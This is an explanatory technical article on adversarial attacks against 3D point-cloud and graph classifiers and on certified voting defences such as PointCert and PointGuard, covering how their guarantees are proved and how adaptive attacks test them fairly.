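# Adapting adversarial attacks to certified defences that vote over parts of an input, and evaluating those defences fairly

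## Point clouds, attacks on them, and the two ways of measuring robustness

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a classifier give it the wrong label. A certified defence is a classifier with a proof that, for a given input, no change below a stated size can alter the label. One family of certified defences uses voting. The defence splits the input into many parts, an ordinary classifier labels each part, and the most common label becomes the output. The proof relies on the fact that a few corrupted elements can change only a few votes.

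The proof guarantees a minimum level of robustness. Researchers measure how much more a defence can withstand by attacking it and counting the inputs that keep their correct label. Most attacks are designed for a single model, which makes it harder to test defences that take a vote among hundreds of predictions. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) proposed a voting defence for 3D point clouds in *PointCert*. They found no existing point-cloud attacks tailored to such defences, so they adapted some to test it.

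### Point clouds and the networks that classify them

A point cloud is an unordered set of points in three-dimensional space, usually sampled from the surface of an object. Each point has x, y and z coordinates, and sometimes information such as colour. Depth cameras and LiDAR scanners (which measure distance with laser light) produce point clouds directly. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026) lists autonomous driving, robotic manipulation and augmented reality among their uses, and notes that real scans are sparse and often incomplete.

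A point cloud classifier takes a cloud and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "chair" or "bottle". The usual benchmark is ModelNet40, which has 12,311 computer-designed models of man-made objects in 40 categories, with 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. Researchers turn each model into a cloud by sampling points from its surface. The number of points varies a lot between papers. A common choice is 1,024, but Zhang and colleagues used 10,000, so ten altered points are about 1% of the input in the first case and 0.1% in the second.

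The pixels of an image sit in a grid, but a cloud of n points can be listed in n! different orders, and all of them should receive the same label. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, solved this with a network that became a common target for attack research. PointNet applies the same function h to every point separately, which turns each point into a vector of K numbers. For each of the K positions it then keeps only the largest value found among all the points, a step known as max pooling. A final set of layers, g, converts the K maxima into one score per class, and the highest score decides the label:

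f({x₁, …, xₙ}) = g(max over i of h(xᵢ))

A maximum does not depend on the order or number of the points. PointNet labelled 89.2% of the ModelNet40 test objects correctly.

Max pooling also matters for security because the output depends only on the points that supply the maxima. There are at most K of these "critical points". Qi and colleagues saw this as a source of robustness, since most points can go missing at random without any effect. But an attacker can choose which points to remove in order to change the maxima, and one well-placed new point can replace many of them at once.

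### Four ways to change a cloud

An attacker who targets an image can only change the values of existing pixels. A cloud can also gain and lose points. Zhang and colleagues distinguish four attacks:

- point addition, which inserts new points anywhere in space;
- point deletion, which removes existing points;
- point modification, which replaces existing points with different ones, and so amounts to a deletion plus an addition;
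- point perturbation, which mixes the other three operations freely.

To compare attacks, they define the perturbation size between the original cloud P and the altered cloud P′ as

d(P, P′) = max(|P|, |P′|) − |P ∩ P′|

where |P| is the number of points in P and P ∩ P′ is the set of points that the two clouds share. The result is the smallest number of additions, deletions and modifications that turns P into P′. Take a cloud of three points, P = {a, b, c}, and let u and v be new points.

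| Change | P′ | Size of the larger cloud | Shared points | d(P, P′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add u | {a, b, c, u} | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Delete c | {a, b} | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Modify c into u | {a, b, u} | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Delete c, add u and v | {a, b, u, v} | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The last change is written as three operations, but its size is 2 because the attacker could get the same result by turning c into u and adding v.

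This measure ignores how far points move. A tiny shift of one point counts the same as a large one, and jittering all 10,000 points of a cloud counts as 10,000 changes even if the jitter is too faint to see. Many papers therefore limit how far points move instead of how many change. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (Naderi and Bajić, 2023), a survey, covers both approaches. The ℓ₀ norm counts changed points, the ℓ₂ norm measures total displacement, and the ℓ∞ norm measures the largest single shift. Robustness under one of these measures implies little about robustness under another.

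### How an attack finds its changes

Training a network adjusts its weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low score. A gradient-based attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input measures how quickly the loss grows as each coordinate of each point increases. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step and moves each coordinate by a fixed amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, moves the cloud back into the permitted range if it has left it.

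Xiang, Qi and Li (2018), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, gave the first extensive treatment of attacks on networks that process 3D data directly. In their attack, the attacker picks a wrong class and minimises the sum of two terms, one for how far that class's score lags behind the best competing score and one for how much the cloud has changed. A point that does not yet exist has no gradient, so to add points they started each new one at the position of an existing point and let the optimisation move it. Adding scattered points produced the chosen wrong class every time. Adding compact clusters near the object succeeded in 99.3% of cases with three clusters and 78.8% with one.

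Those attacks did not try to keep the number of changed points low. Kim, Hua and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds*, added a penalty on that number and still fooled PointNet more than 89% of the time on ModelNet40 while changing about 4% of 1,024 points, or roughly 40. In one example, moving 15 points caused a bed to be classified as a glass box. Zhang and colleagues found that adding or modifying a single point out of 10,000 substantially reduced the accuracy of an undefended classifier. Their definition of the attack sets no limit on where the point may go. This probably explains much of the drop in accuracy, because a point far outside the object can produce feature values that no ordinary point would.

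### What the attacker knows, and why defences without proofs failed

An attack is white-box if the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can therefore compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. Without gradients, the attacker can still try a transfer attack, computing the altered cloud on another model and submitting it to the target, hoping that both make the same mistake.

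An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence, with full knowledge of how that defence works. White-box access alone does not make an attack adaptive. An attacker who has all the weights can run a standard attack and fail because one step of the defence blocks the gradient. Such a failure is weak evidence that no harmful input exists.

*Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (2019) reported that simple defences worked against white-box attacks, and concluded that point-cloud classifiers were easier to defend than image classifiers. A year later, in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020) used adaptive attacks on two prominent defences and reached a 100% success rate against both.

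One of the two, DUP-Net, deletes outlying points, then fills the cloud in again with a second network. The deletion is all-or-nothing and has no useful gradient, so Sun and colleagues treated it as a fixed mask within each round of the attack and let the gradient flow through the remaining points. The other defence, GvG-PointNet++, learns to predict the object's centre from each local region and discards regions whose prediction is too far off. The original test used gradients of the ordinary classification loss, which the discarding step disrupts. Sun and colleagues added a term that kept the centre predictions accurate while the attack pushed the classifier towards a wrong label. With the same limit on total displacement (0.08), accuracy fell from 25.2% under the original test to 7.5% under the adapted one.

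DUP-Net and GvG-PointNet++ are empirical defences, which means that the evidence for them comes from the attacks people have tried. The weakness has persisted. In *3D-ANC*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a network hardened by adversarial training, which means training on attacked examples, and measured 22.7% accuracy under one gradient attack and 2.5% under another attack unlike those used in training. A certified defence provides a proof that covers every change up to some size, including changes that no one has thought of yet. Zhang and colleagues cite Sun and colleagues' result as a reason to want such proofs, but wrongly describe the broken defences as based on adversarial training.

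### Certified accuracy, empirical accuracy and the inequality between them

The certified perturbation size of a cloud is the largest number of changed points for which the proof guarantees the same label. That label can still be wrong, so certified accuracy at t is the share of test clouds that the classifier labels correctly and whose certified perturbation size is at least t.

Empirical accuracy at t is the share of test clouds that the classifier still labels correctly after a particular attack has changed at most t points in each one.

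A user of the classifier wants to know its worst-case accuracy at t, which is the share of test clouds that keep their correct label under every possible change of at most t points. Neither number measures this exactly, and nobody can measure it by trying every change, because an added point can go anywhere and there are infinitely many possibilities. But the worst-case accuracy lies between the two numbers, which we can show by considering one test cloud at a time.

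Suppose a cloud counts towards certified accuracy at t. Its label is correct, and the proof shows that no change of up to t points can alter it. The label is then correct under all such changes, so the cloud also counts towards worst-case accuracy. Now suppose a cloud counts towards worst-case accuracy. Whatever altered cloud the attack produces is one of the permitted changes, so the label survives it, and the cloud counts towards empirical accuracy as well. Adding up over the test set gives

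certified accuracy at t ≤ worst-case accuracy at t ≤ empirical accuracy at t

The chain holds only if all three figures refer to the same classifier, the same test clouds and the same set of permitted changes. For example, a certificate against deleted points and an experiment with added points do not bound the same quantity. Some certificates also rely on random sampling, and for them the left-hand inequality has a small chance of being wrong.

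The right-hand side depends on the strength of the attack, as the results for DUP-Net show. The defence labelled 86.3% of unaltered clouds correctly. Its accuracy was 84.5% under an attack computed on plain PointNet and transferred, the test used in the original DUP-Net paper. Accuracy fell to 74.7% when Sun and colleagues computed the attack on PointNet together with the network that refills the cloud, but still ignored the removal of outliers. The adaptive attack reduced it to 0.0%. The defence was the same in all three tests. DUP-Net has no certificate, so its lower figure was always zero, and the weak attacks inflated only the upper figure.

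The comparison is flawed because the adaptive attack moved the points about twice as far in total as the transferred one (1.62 against 0.77). But the larger displacement cannot explain most of the drop, because a PGD attack that moved each coordinate by at most 0.01, in clouds scaled to run from −1 to 1, left DUP-Net with 5.4% accuracy.

Evaluators who run several attacks must also choose which figure to report. In *Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models* (2025), an unprotected baseline scored 71.0% on clean clouds, 63.8% under PGD, 0.0% under four other white-box attacks, and 21.1% on average over all eight attacks tested. If the attacker can choose any of the eight, the lowest result shows that worst-case accuracy is zero, so the average is a needlessly loose upper bound on it.

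Certified accuracy can be far below accuracy under attack, even when the attack is a serious one. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025) presents a voting defence with a certificate that covers attacks of limited total displacement. Its certified accuracy reaches zero at a displacement of about 0.12, yet it still classified more than 70% of test clouds correctly under a PGD attack at 1.0. At that strength, the true worst-case accuracy could lie anywhere between zero and the accuracy measured under PGD.

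The inequality sometimes proves that one classifier is more robust than another. *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021), which presents a voting defence that draws its parts of the cloud at random, reported 69.7% certified accuracy on ModelNet40 when an attacker may modify 30 points, while an attack of that size cut undefended PointNet's accuracy to 0%. The first figure is a lower limit for PointGuard and the second is an upper limit for PointNet, so no future attack can reverse the ranking at that size. Comparing two empirical accuracies can't prove a ranking in this way, because the defence with the higher accuracy may have faced a weaker attack.

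## How a vote over parts of an input produces a guarantee

The certified figures in such comparisons come from an argument about how many votes an attacker can change. The argument holds for any classifier. PointCert uses the simplest version for point clouds, because each point belongs to exactly one voting part.

### From points to votes

PointCert divides a cloud into m groups. A group is a part of the input that receives one vote, and the model that labels the groups is the base classifier. Zhang and colleagues used 400 groups by default. The procedure has four steps:

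1. Write each coordinate of a point as text, join the pieces into one string, and pass the string to a hash function, which turns any string into a large whole number.
2. Divide that number by m. The remainder determines the point's group.
3. Run the base classifier on every group that contains at least one point. Empty groups have no vote.
4. Return the label with the most votes. If labels tie, the one that comes first in a fixed list wins.

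When a cloud of 10,000 points is split into 400 groups, each group has about 25 points. Even close neighbours have unrelated hash values, so the points in each group come from all over the object and form a very sparse version of the whole shape. The groups are so small that classifying all of them takes about half a second per cloud.

The guarantee relies on each point's group depending only on that point's coordinates. If the defence instead numbered the points in a list and dealt them out to the groups in turn, an attacker who inserted one point at the head of the list would push every later point into the next group, and all 400 votes could change. The tie rule serves a similar purpose. If the defence broke ties at random, the same cloud could receive different labels on different runs, which would make a deterministic guarantee hard to prove.

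Zhang and colleagues chose MD5, a cryptographic hash function, because its outputs are close to uniform, which makes the groups similar in size. They also tried a simpler hash based on the first four digits of the average of a point's coordinates, but it produced less even groups and lower certified accuracy, since the base classifier is more likely to mislabel a group with very few points. The hash function does not need to be secret, because the proof allows for an attacker who shifts a new point by tiny amounts until it falls into a chosen group.

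### Counting the votes an attacker can change

Adding or deleting a point affects only the group that contains it. Modifying a point changes its coordinates and therefore its hash value, so the point can move from one group to another and affect both. The impact factor τ is the largest number of groups that one changed element can affect. It is 1 for additions and deletions, and 2 for modifications and for attacks that mix all three operations.

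After t changes, at most τt groups differ from the originals. The base classifier receives exactly the same input as before in all the other groups, so those votes stay the same. In the worst case, every affected group had voted for the winner y and now votes for a single rival l. The winner loses τt votes and the rival gains τt. The winner survives if

M_y − τt ≥ M_l + τt + I(y > l) for every l ≠ y

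where M_l is the number of votes for label l in the original cloud. The term I(y > l) is 1 if the rival comes earlier in the list of labels, and would therefore win a tie, and 0 otherwise. Solving for the largest whole number t gives the certified perturbation size:

t(P) = ⌊ (M_y − max over l ≠ y of (M_l + I(y > l))) / (2τ) ⌋

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. Apart from the tie term, the numerator is the vote margin, which is the number of votes for the winning label minus the number for the runner-up.

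In a cloud with 400 non-empty groups, 260 might vote "chair" and 90 "sofa", with the rest scattered over other labels. The margin is 170, so if "chair" wins ties, the formula certifies 170/2 = 85 additions. After 85 well-placed additions the count could be 175 to 175, which "chair" still wins, but an 86th could make it 174 to 176. For modifications, the formula gives 170/4 = 42.5, which rounds down to 42. If "sofa" won ties instead, the certificate would be 84 additions and still 42 modifications.

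The proof limits the number of affected groups, and the limit on inserted points follows from that. An attacker could insert a thousand points into this cloud without changing the label if they all fell into the same 85 groups. The certified number of points is smaller because, in the worst case, every new point lands in a different group.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that their formula is tight. For a given cloud P and hash function, there exist an altered cloud P′ with a perturbation size of at most t(P) + 1 and a base classifier f′ such that the vote built on f′ gives P and P′ different labels. The proof constructs both. In the example, P′ adds one point to each of 86 groups that vote "chair", and f′ labels those altered groups "sofa" while labelling the original groups exactly as before. The vote then goes to "sofa" by 176 to 174.

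The classifier f′ is hypothetical, built for the proof. The theorem shows that the vote counts alone cannot yield a larger certificate, since they are also compatible with f′. It does not imply that the deployed base classifier fails at 86 additions. A real network may keep the label "chair" on many groups that have gained one hostile point, and then the cloud can withstand more than 85 additions. Proving this would require facts about the network itself, such as a limit on how much one extra point can change its scores.

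### Random subsets and random noise

PointCert is a partition-based defence, so its groups are disjoint. PointGuard, by Liu and colleagues, is a subsampling-based defence whose groups are overlapping random subsets of k points. In principle, PointGuard gives a cloud the label that the base classifier assigns to the largest share of all possible k-point subsets. The winning label's share is p_y, and the runner-up's is p_e.

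If an attacker modifies r of the n points, every subset that contains none of them keeps its label. The share of subsets that contain at least one is

q = 1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k points from n. In the worst case all of these subsets switch from the winner to the runner-up, so the label is safe as long as 2q < p_y − p_e. This is the same reasoning as for PointCert, with shares of subsets in place of counts of groups. Liu and colleagues proved that their bound is tight too, again without assumptions about the base classifier.

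A changed point can affect a larger share of the votes in PointGuard than in PointCert. Zhang and colleagues ran PointGuard on 10,000-point clouds with k = 256, so a given point appears in about 2.6% of the subsets. In PointCert, it appears in one of 400 groups, or 0.25%. If fifty points are changed, about 73% of PointGuard's subsets contain at least one of them. If those fifty are added points, they affect at most 50 of PointCert's 400 groups, or 12.5%.

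PointGuard's condition can only hold if q is below one half, which limits how many perturbed points it can certify. With n = 10,000 and k = 256, the limit is 26 modified points, even if every subset votes for the correct label. The limit for added points is also 26. Zhang and colleagues reported certified accuracy at 50 perturbed points of 0% for PointGuard and 79% for PointCert, but PointGuard's result would therefore have been zero with any base classifier. They had chosen k = 256 so that the two defences would have similar certified accuracy on unaltered clouds. Smaller subsets raise the limit, which is 86 modified points with Liu and colleagues' default settings of k = 16 and clouds of 2,048 points.

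PointGuard's guarantee is also probabilistic. There are too many subsets, C(n, k), to classify them all, so the defence samples some, 10,000 by default, and counts their votes. From the counts it computes a lower limit for p_y and an upper limit for p_e. Both limits are correct with probability at least 1 − α, and Liu and colleagues set α to 0.0001. If the sample is unrepresentative, the certified size can be too large. If the lower limit for the winner does not exceed the upper limit for the runner-up, the defence gives no label.

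Fixing the seed of the random number generator would remove chance, because the same cloud would always produce the same subsets, but it would also remove almost all of the certificate. The generator picks positions in a list of points, and one extra point changes the list, so in the worst case every subset changes. An added point then has an impact factor of N, the number of subsets. Even a unanimous vote has a margin of only N, and N/(2N) rounds down to zero certified points. Zhang and colleagues tried a fixed seed and found low certified accuracy. With fresh random draws, the attacker has to choose the new point before the defence draws the subsets, and the point ends up in about 2.6% of them on average. The error probability α covers the very unlikely case where the point lands in nearly all of them.

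Randomised smoothing also takes a vote, but over noisy copies of the whole cloud rather than parts of it. It adds random Gaussian noise to every coordinate of every point in each copy and returns the label that the base classifier gives most often. Every copy contains every changed point, so the proof relies on the noise rather than on a count of unaffected votes. If the attacker moves the points by only a small total distance, the noisy copies of the original and altered clouds have similar distributions, so the share of votes for each label cannot change much. This gives a limit on total displacement, which researchers then have to convert into a number of points. Smoothing also requires the cloud to keep the same number of points, so it can certify modifications but not additions or deletions. Its guarantee, like PointGuard's, is probabilistic because both defences estimate vote shares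 from a sample.

### The same count for training sets, features and graphs

PointCert's proof also applies to elements other than points. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) had already used the argument against poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data instead of the input. The defence hashes each training example into one group and trains a separate base classifier on each group. At test time, every base classifier receives the whole input and casts one vote. A corrupted training example can affect only the classifier whose group contains it.

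Training has to be deterministic, because otherwise a classifier's vote could change even when its training data had not. Levine and Feizi therefore sorted the examples within each group before training and fixed the random seed. Their formula for the certified size is the same as PointCert's with τ = 1. They count an altered example as two changes, a removal and an insertion, while Zhang and colleagues count a modified point as one change with an impact factor of 2, but the resulting guarantee is the same.

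Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, stated the argument in general form. Their theorem covers any data set D that consists of objects an attacker might corrupt and other data that is known to be clean. In the notation used above, the vote gives the same label on the corrupted version D′ as long as

τ · d(D, D′) ≤ ⌊ (M_y − max over l ≠ y of (M_l + I(y > l))) / 2 ⌋

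d is any suitable measure of the distance between the two data sets, and τ is the number of groups that one unit of distance can affect. The rule that assigns an object to a group may use only the object and the clean data. Gosch and colleagues stated the theorem for poisoned training sets, but the proof relies only on counting changed votes, so the same reasoning applies to a test input.

Data that the attacker cannot corrupt can help assign parts of the input to groups. For example, when the attacker can corrupt only the edges of a graph, Gosch and colleagues hash each edge by the features of the two nodes it connects. This is safe because the attacker cannot change those features; otherwise, altering one node would move all of its edges into new groups.

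Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, divided the features instead of the examples. If the training set is a table with one example per row, each model sees only its own columns, both in training and at test time, whereas Deep Partition Aggregation divides the rows. If each column comes from a different sensor, an attacker who controls one sensor can corrupt every row of the training set and the test input as well. This would defeat a defence that tolerates only a few bad rows, but it affects only one vote when the columns are divided. The attacker also cannot turn one column into another, so the defence can use a fixed assignment without a hash, and a modified feature has an impact factor of 1.

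Graphs are harder to divide because their parts influence each other. In a graph neural network, each node repeatedly updates its representation using those of its neighbours, a process called message passing. An attacker can therefore affect many nodes by adding one with many edges. *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) uses two methods of dividing a test graph to limit this influence.

Their edge-centric division hashes each edge into one group. Every group keeps all the nodes but only its own edges. When the task is to label existing nodes, a new node with three edges can then affect at most three votes, because in every other group it has no neighbours to pass messages to. However, an attacker can give the new node hundreds of edges, which could affect many more votes.

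The node-centric division replaces each edge with two directed edges, one in each direction, and assigns all the outgoing edges of a node to the same group. The new node can then send messages in only one group, so it affects at most one vote however many edges it has. To label a whole graph, Li and Wang also remove from each group all the nodes that belong to other groups. Otherwise, a network that averages over all the nodes would include the new node in every group, even those where it sends no messages.

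In *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) apply the two divisions to training graphs in a defence named PGNNCert. They train one classifier on the first group from every training graph, another on the second group, and so on. In the proof, they then count how many of the trained classifiers an attacker could have altered.

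| Defence | What it divides | Change | Votes the change can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCert | points of the input | one point added or deleted | 1 |
| PointCert | points of the input | one point modified | 2 |
| Deep Partition Aggregation | training examples | one example inserted or removed | 1 |
| Hammoudeh and Lowd | features | one feature corrupted throughout the data | 1 |
| AGNNCert, edge-centric | edges of the input graph | one node added with e edges | up to e |
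| AGNNCert, node-centric | outgoing edges of each node | one node added with any number of edges | 1 |

### Choosing the number of groups

A vote among m groups has a margin of at most m, so it can certify at most m/2 changes with an impact factor of 1, or m/4 with an impact factor of 2. For example, PointCert with 400 groups can certify at most 200 added points or 100 modified points. More groups raise this ceiling but leave less data in each group, so the base classifier makes more mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that PointCert with fewer groups was more accurate on unaltered point clouds, but its certified accuracy fell to zero at a smaller number of changed points.

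Levine and Feizi measured the trade-off on MNIST (60,000 training images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 small training photographs in ten classes). The table's last column gives how many training images can be inserted or removed with the defence still certifying at least half of the test images.

| Data set | Groups | Accuracy of base classifiers | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes for half the test set |
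|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |

The vote can be far more accurate than the individual base classifiers. With 3,000 groups on MNIST, the base classifiers are wrong half the time, but their errors are spread over nine wrong digits, so the correct digit usually still gets the most votes.

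Using more groups increased the certified size on MNIST and reduced it on CIFAR-10. The certified size is roughly half the number of groups times the gap between the winner's and runner-up's shares of the vote. On MNIST, going from 1,200 to 3,000 groups multiplied the number of votes by 2.5, while the gap implied by the table's last column fell from about 75% to 34%, so the certified size grew. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 groups multiplied the number of votes by five, but the gap fell from about 36% to 4%, so the certified size shrank.

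The guarantee is limited by how well a base classifier can do with little data, which depends on what the attacker can change. If the attacker can change labels but not images, every base classifier can safely learn from all the images, and only the labels need to be split into groups. In Levine and Feizi's version of this defence, base classifiers reached 75.83% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 groups. The defence certified half of the test images against 392 changed labels, close to the maximum of 500.

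For point clouds, the main problem is that a network trained on whole objects does poorly on 25 scattered points. Zhang and colleagues got the best certified accuracy by training the base classifier on groups instead of whole clouds. For users who cannot retrain the classifier, they added a second network that fills in the missing parts of each group's shape before classification. They trained this network to reproduce the full cloud and to produce clouds that the classifier labels correctly. Adding it improved certified accuracy, but less than retraining did. The proof holds for any base classifier, so neither remedy affects it.

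A defence can also raise its certified accuracy by dividing the input differently, without changing the number of groups. For images, Hammoudeh and Lowd gave each model pixels at regular intervals across the whole picture. On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points over a random division, probably because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information.

They also replaced the simple majority with a run-off election, which others had developed for poisoning defences. In the second round, each model votes for whichever of the two leading labels it scores higher, so models that first voted for other labels also affect the result. An attacker has to keep the winner out of the top two or make it lose the second round. At its best setting, the run-off certified half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 13 changed pixels, compared with 11 for the simple majority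 at its own best setting.

Division can work badly on graphs when the data is sparse. Gosch and colleagues used Cora-ML, a citation network with 2,810 nodes in seven classes. With 40% of the nodes labelled for training, dividing the nodes into 281 groups leaves an average of four labels per group, fewer than the number of classes. Accuracy fell from about 79% for an undivided network to about 40% with only 80 groups. When they divided the edges instead, using more than 50 groups left almost no connections within any group.

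A simple network that ignores the edges and uses only each node's own features is a useful baseline. Changing the edges cannot affect its predictions, so its ordinary accuracy is also its certified accuracy against any number of changed edges. Gosch and colleagues ran the node-centric version of PGNNCert with 60 groups and found that its certified accuracy against changed edges was below this baseline on every data set they tried. The certificates were valid, but a user worried about such attacks would have had higher certified accuracy by ignoring the edges.

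Their own remedy is to let each group fill in its missing data. For labels, they spread the known labels along the graph's edges, then train a network and add its most confident predictions as labels. For edges, they train a network on the group and connect nodes that it confidently places in the same class. Each group uses only its own share of the data that an attacker could corrupt, so one changed label or edge still affects at most one vote. This brought accuracy back to 70–80% in most cases and allowed them to use 800 groups for edges. The method assumes that connected nodes tend to belong to the same class. In tests on artificial graphs, it began to help only when at least 60% of the edges joined nodes of the same class.

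## Why an attack built for one model fails against a vote

The easiest way to test a voting defence is to compute an attack on an ordinary, undefended classifier, submit the altered inputs to the defence and count the correct labels. This test tends to overstate the defence's robustness, because the attack was built for a different problem. An attack on PointNet has to make one network misclassify a whole point cloud. To change PointCert's label, an attacker has to change enough separate votes, each of which the network computes from about 25 points.

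### Changes that land in the wrong groups

An attack on a whole cloud places new points without regard to the hash function, so they fall into effectively random groups. In the earlier example, 260 of 400 groups voted "chair" and 90 voted "sofa". The certificate does not rule out 86 added points changing the label, but each would have to land in a different "chair" group.

Suppose the attacker adds 100 points without regard to the hash. Some will share a group, and others will fall into groups that already vote "sofa". On average, the 100 points reach about 89 groups, of which 58 vote "chair". Even if all 89 then voted "sofa", "chair" would still win by about 202 votes to 159. An attacker who ignores the hash needs about 142 points to tie the vote, assuming one added point is enough to change any group's vote to "sofa".

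One altered point will often not be enough to change a group's vote, because attacks on whole clouds can rely on the combined effect of several points. The 15 points that Kim and colleagues moved to make a model classify a bed as a glass box would probably all end up in different groups.

A single-model attack does not control which group each point lands in. An attacker who knows the hash function can do this by shifting each point slightly until it lands in the right group, which takes about 400 tries on average.

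### No gradient through the hash or the vote

A gradient attack needs a loss that changes smoothly as points move. The hash prevents this, since changing the last digit of one coordinate moves the point to an unrelated group. Voting also prevents it, because a base classifier votes only for its highest-scoring label, even though its scores vary smoothly with its input. Most small movements change no votes, so the gradient of the vote count is zero almost everywhere, and the count jumps where a vote does change.

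Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences that do not give an attacker useful gradients. Some contain a step with no usable gradient, some produce random gradients, and some make the gradient vanish or explode. Seven of nine uncertified defences from one machine learning conference relied on such effects, and attackers could get around them. The hash and the hard count in a voting defence create the same difficulty for a gradient attack, but there is a better reason for using them, because they are part of the proof.

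Attackers often replace a step that blocks the gradient with a smooth substitute when they compute the gradient. If the step's output is close to its input, the substitute can return the input unchanged. A vote turns a list of scores into a single label, so that substitute does not work here, as Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020) noted in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*.

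As an alternative, *MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) used a softened vote against ensembles (sets of models that decide jointly). It divided each model's scores by 0.1 before converting them to probabilities. With two classes and scores of 2.0 and 1.5, the ordinary conversion gives the leading class 62%, while the softened vote gives it 99%, which is almost a full vote but still has a gradient. If the lead is 3 points instead of 0.5, the gradient is practically zero, so the softened vote gives an attack little guidance on models that strongly favour the correct class.

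### Base classifiers with different weaknesses

A transfer attack works only if both models make the same mistake. The way a voting defence is trained makes this less likely. PointCert's base classifier gives the best certificates when trained on sparse groups, and in Deep Partition Aggregation each base classifier is trained on different examples.

Devvrit and colleagues measured how much an image classifier's training method affects the direction in which an attack changes the input. They attacked pairs of networks in the same way and took the cosine of the angle between the resulting changes, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The average cosine was 0.485 for two networks trained by the same method, TRADES, from different random starting weights, and 0.2 for a TRADES network and one trained with standard adversarial training.

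*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) gives an extreme case, using three networks trained with DVERGE, a method that deliberately gives networks different weaknesses. Each network was about 87% accurate under attacks computed on the others, but attacks computed on the network itself defeated it completely. Testing only with transferred attacks would therefore have greatly overstated the robustness of all three.

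### Averaging the loss over groups

The usual repair is expectation over transformation, which Athalye and colleagues used against randomised defences. The attacker runs the defence several times on the same input, computes the gradient of the loss each time, and follows the average:

average gradient ≈ (1/s) · Σ ∇L(fᵢ(x), y)

Here fᵢ is the classifier in the i-th of s random draws and y is the correct label. Against PointGuard, each draw would be a random subset of points. An attack on PointCert needs no sampling, because the attacker can average over all 400 groups exactly.

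This helps with randomness and with differences between base classifiers, since the attacker now works on the models that vote. But it matters what the attacker averages. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, compared two objectives for attacking randomised smoothing, the defence that votes over noisy copies of an input. Let pᵢ be the probability that the base classifier gives the correct class on copy i of m:

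- average loss: (1/m) · Σ (−log pᵢ)
- loss of the average prediction: −log((1/m) · Σ pᵢ)

The average log loss and the log loss of the average probability differ in how they treat copies that the classifier already gets wrong. In the gradient of the first, the term ∇log pᵢ has weight 1/m for every copy. In the gradient of the second, its weight is pᵢ / Σpⱼ, so a copy with pᵢ near zero has almost no influence, and the attack focuses on copies that still support the correct class.

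Earlier work had attacked smoothed classifiers by averaging the loss over noisy copies of the input, and found this ineffective. Salman and colleagues got much stronger attacks by averaging the predictions first and then taking the loss, using up to 128 noisy copies per step. When they trained base classifiers on these attacks, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a displacement of 0.5 reached 58%, up from 43% for the best earlier smoothing method.

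They also described an estimate that works directly on hard votes. It needs no gradient of the network, because the added noise makes the share of votes a smooth function of the input even though each vote changes abruptly. The attack was weak in practice, and they suspected that the estimate varied too much from sample to sample. A partition-based defence adds no noise, so its vote count is not smoothed this way.

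Neither objective is the vote margin. In an example with five groups and two classes, an attacker might choose between two attacks. All values use natural logarithms.

| | Probability of the correct class in each group | Votes for the correct class | Average loss | Loss of the average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.001, 0.001, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 3 of 5 | 2.83 | 0.62 |
| Attack B | 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.9, 0.9 | 2 of 5 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

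Only attack B changes the label, but attack A scores higher on both objectives. The average loss keeps growing as a group becomes more confident in the wrong answer, even though a wrong vote counts the same however confident it is. Using the loss of the average prediction reduces this error but does not remove it. An attacker would do better to look for the votes that are easiest to change.

### Two classifiers in the plane

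An averaged gradient can also spread a limited change so thinly that it flips no votes. Dbouk and Shanbhag illustrate this with two linear classifiers. In a version with simple numbers, the input is a point (u, v) that starts at (0, 0). One classifier is correct as long as u is below 1, and the other as long as v is below 1. The attacker may move the point a distance of at most 1.2.

Moving to (1.2, 0) fools one classifier, and moving to (0, 1.2) fools the other. The averaged gradient weights both directions equally, so it leads along the diagonal to about (0.85, 0.85), where both classifiers are still correct. To fool both, the attacker would have to reach (1, 1), at a distance of 1.41.

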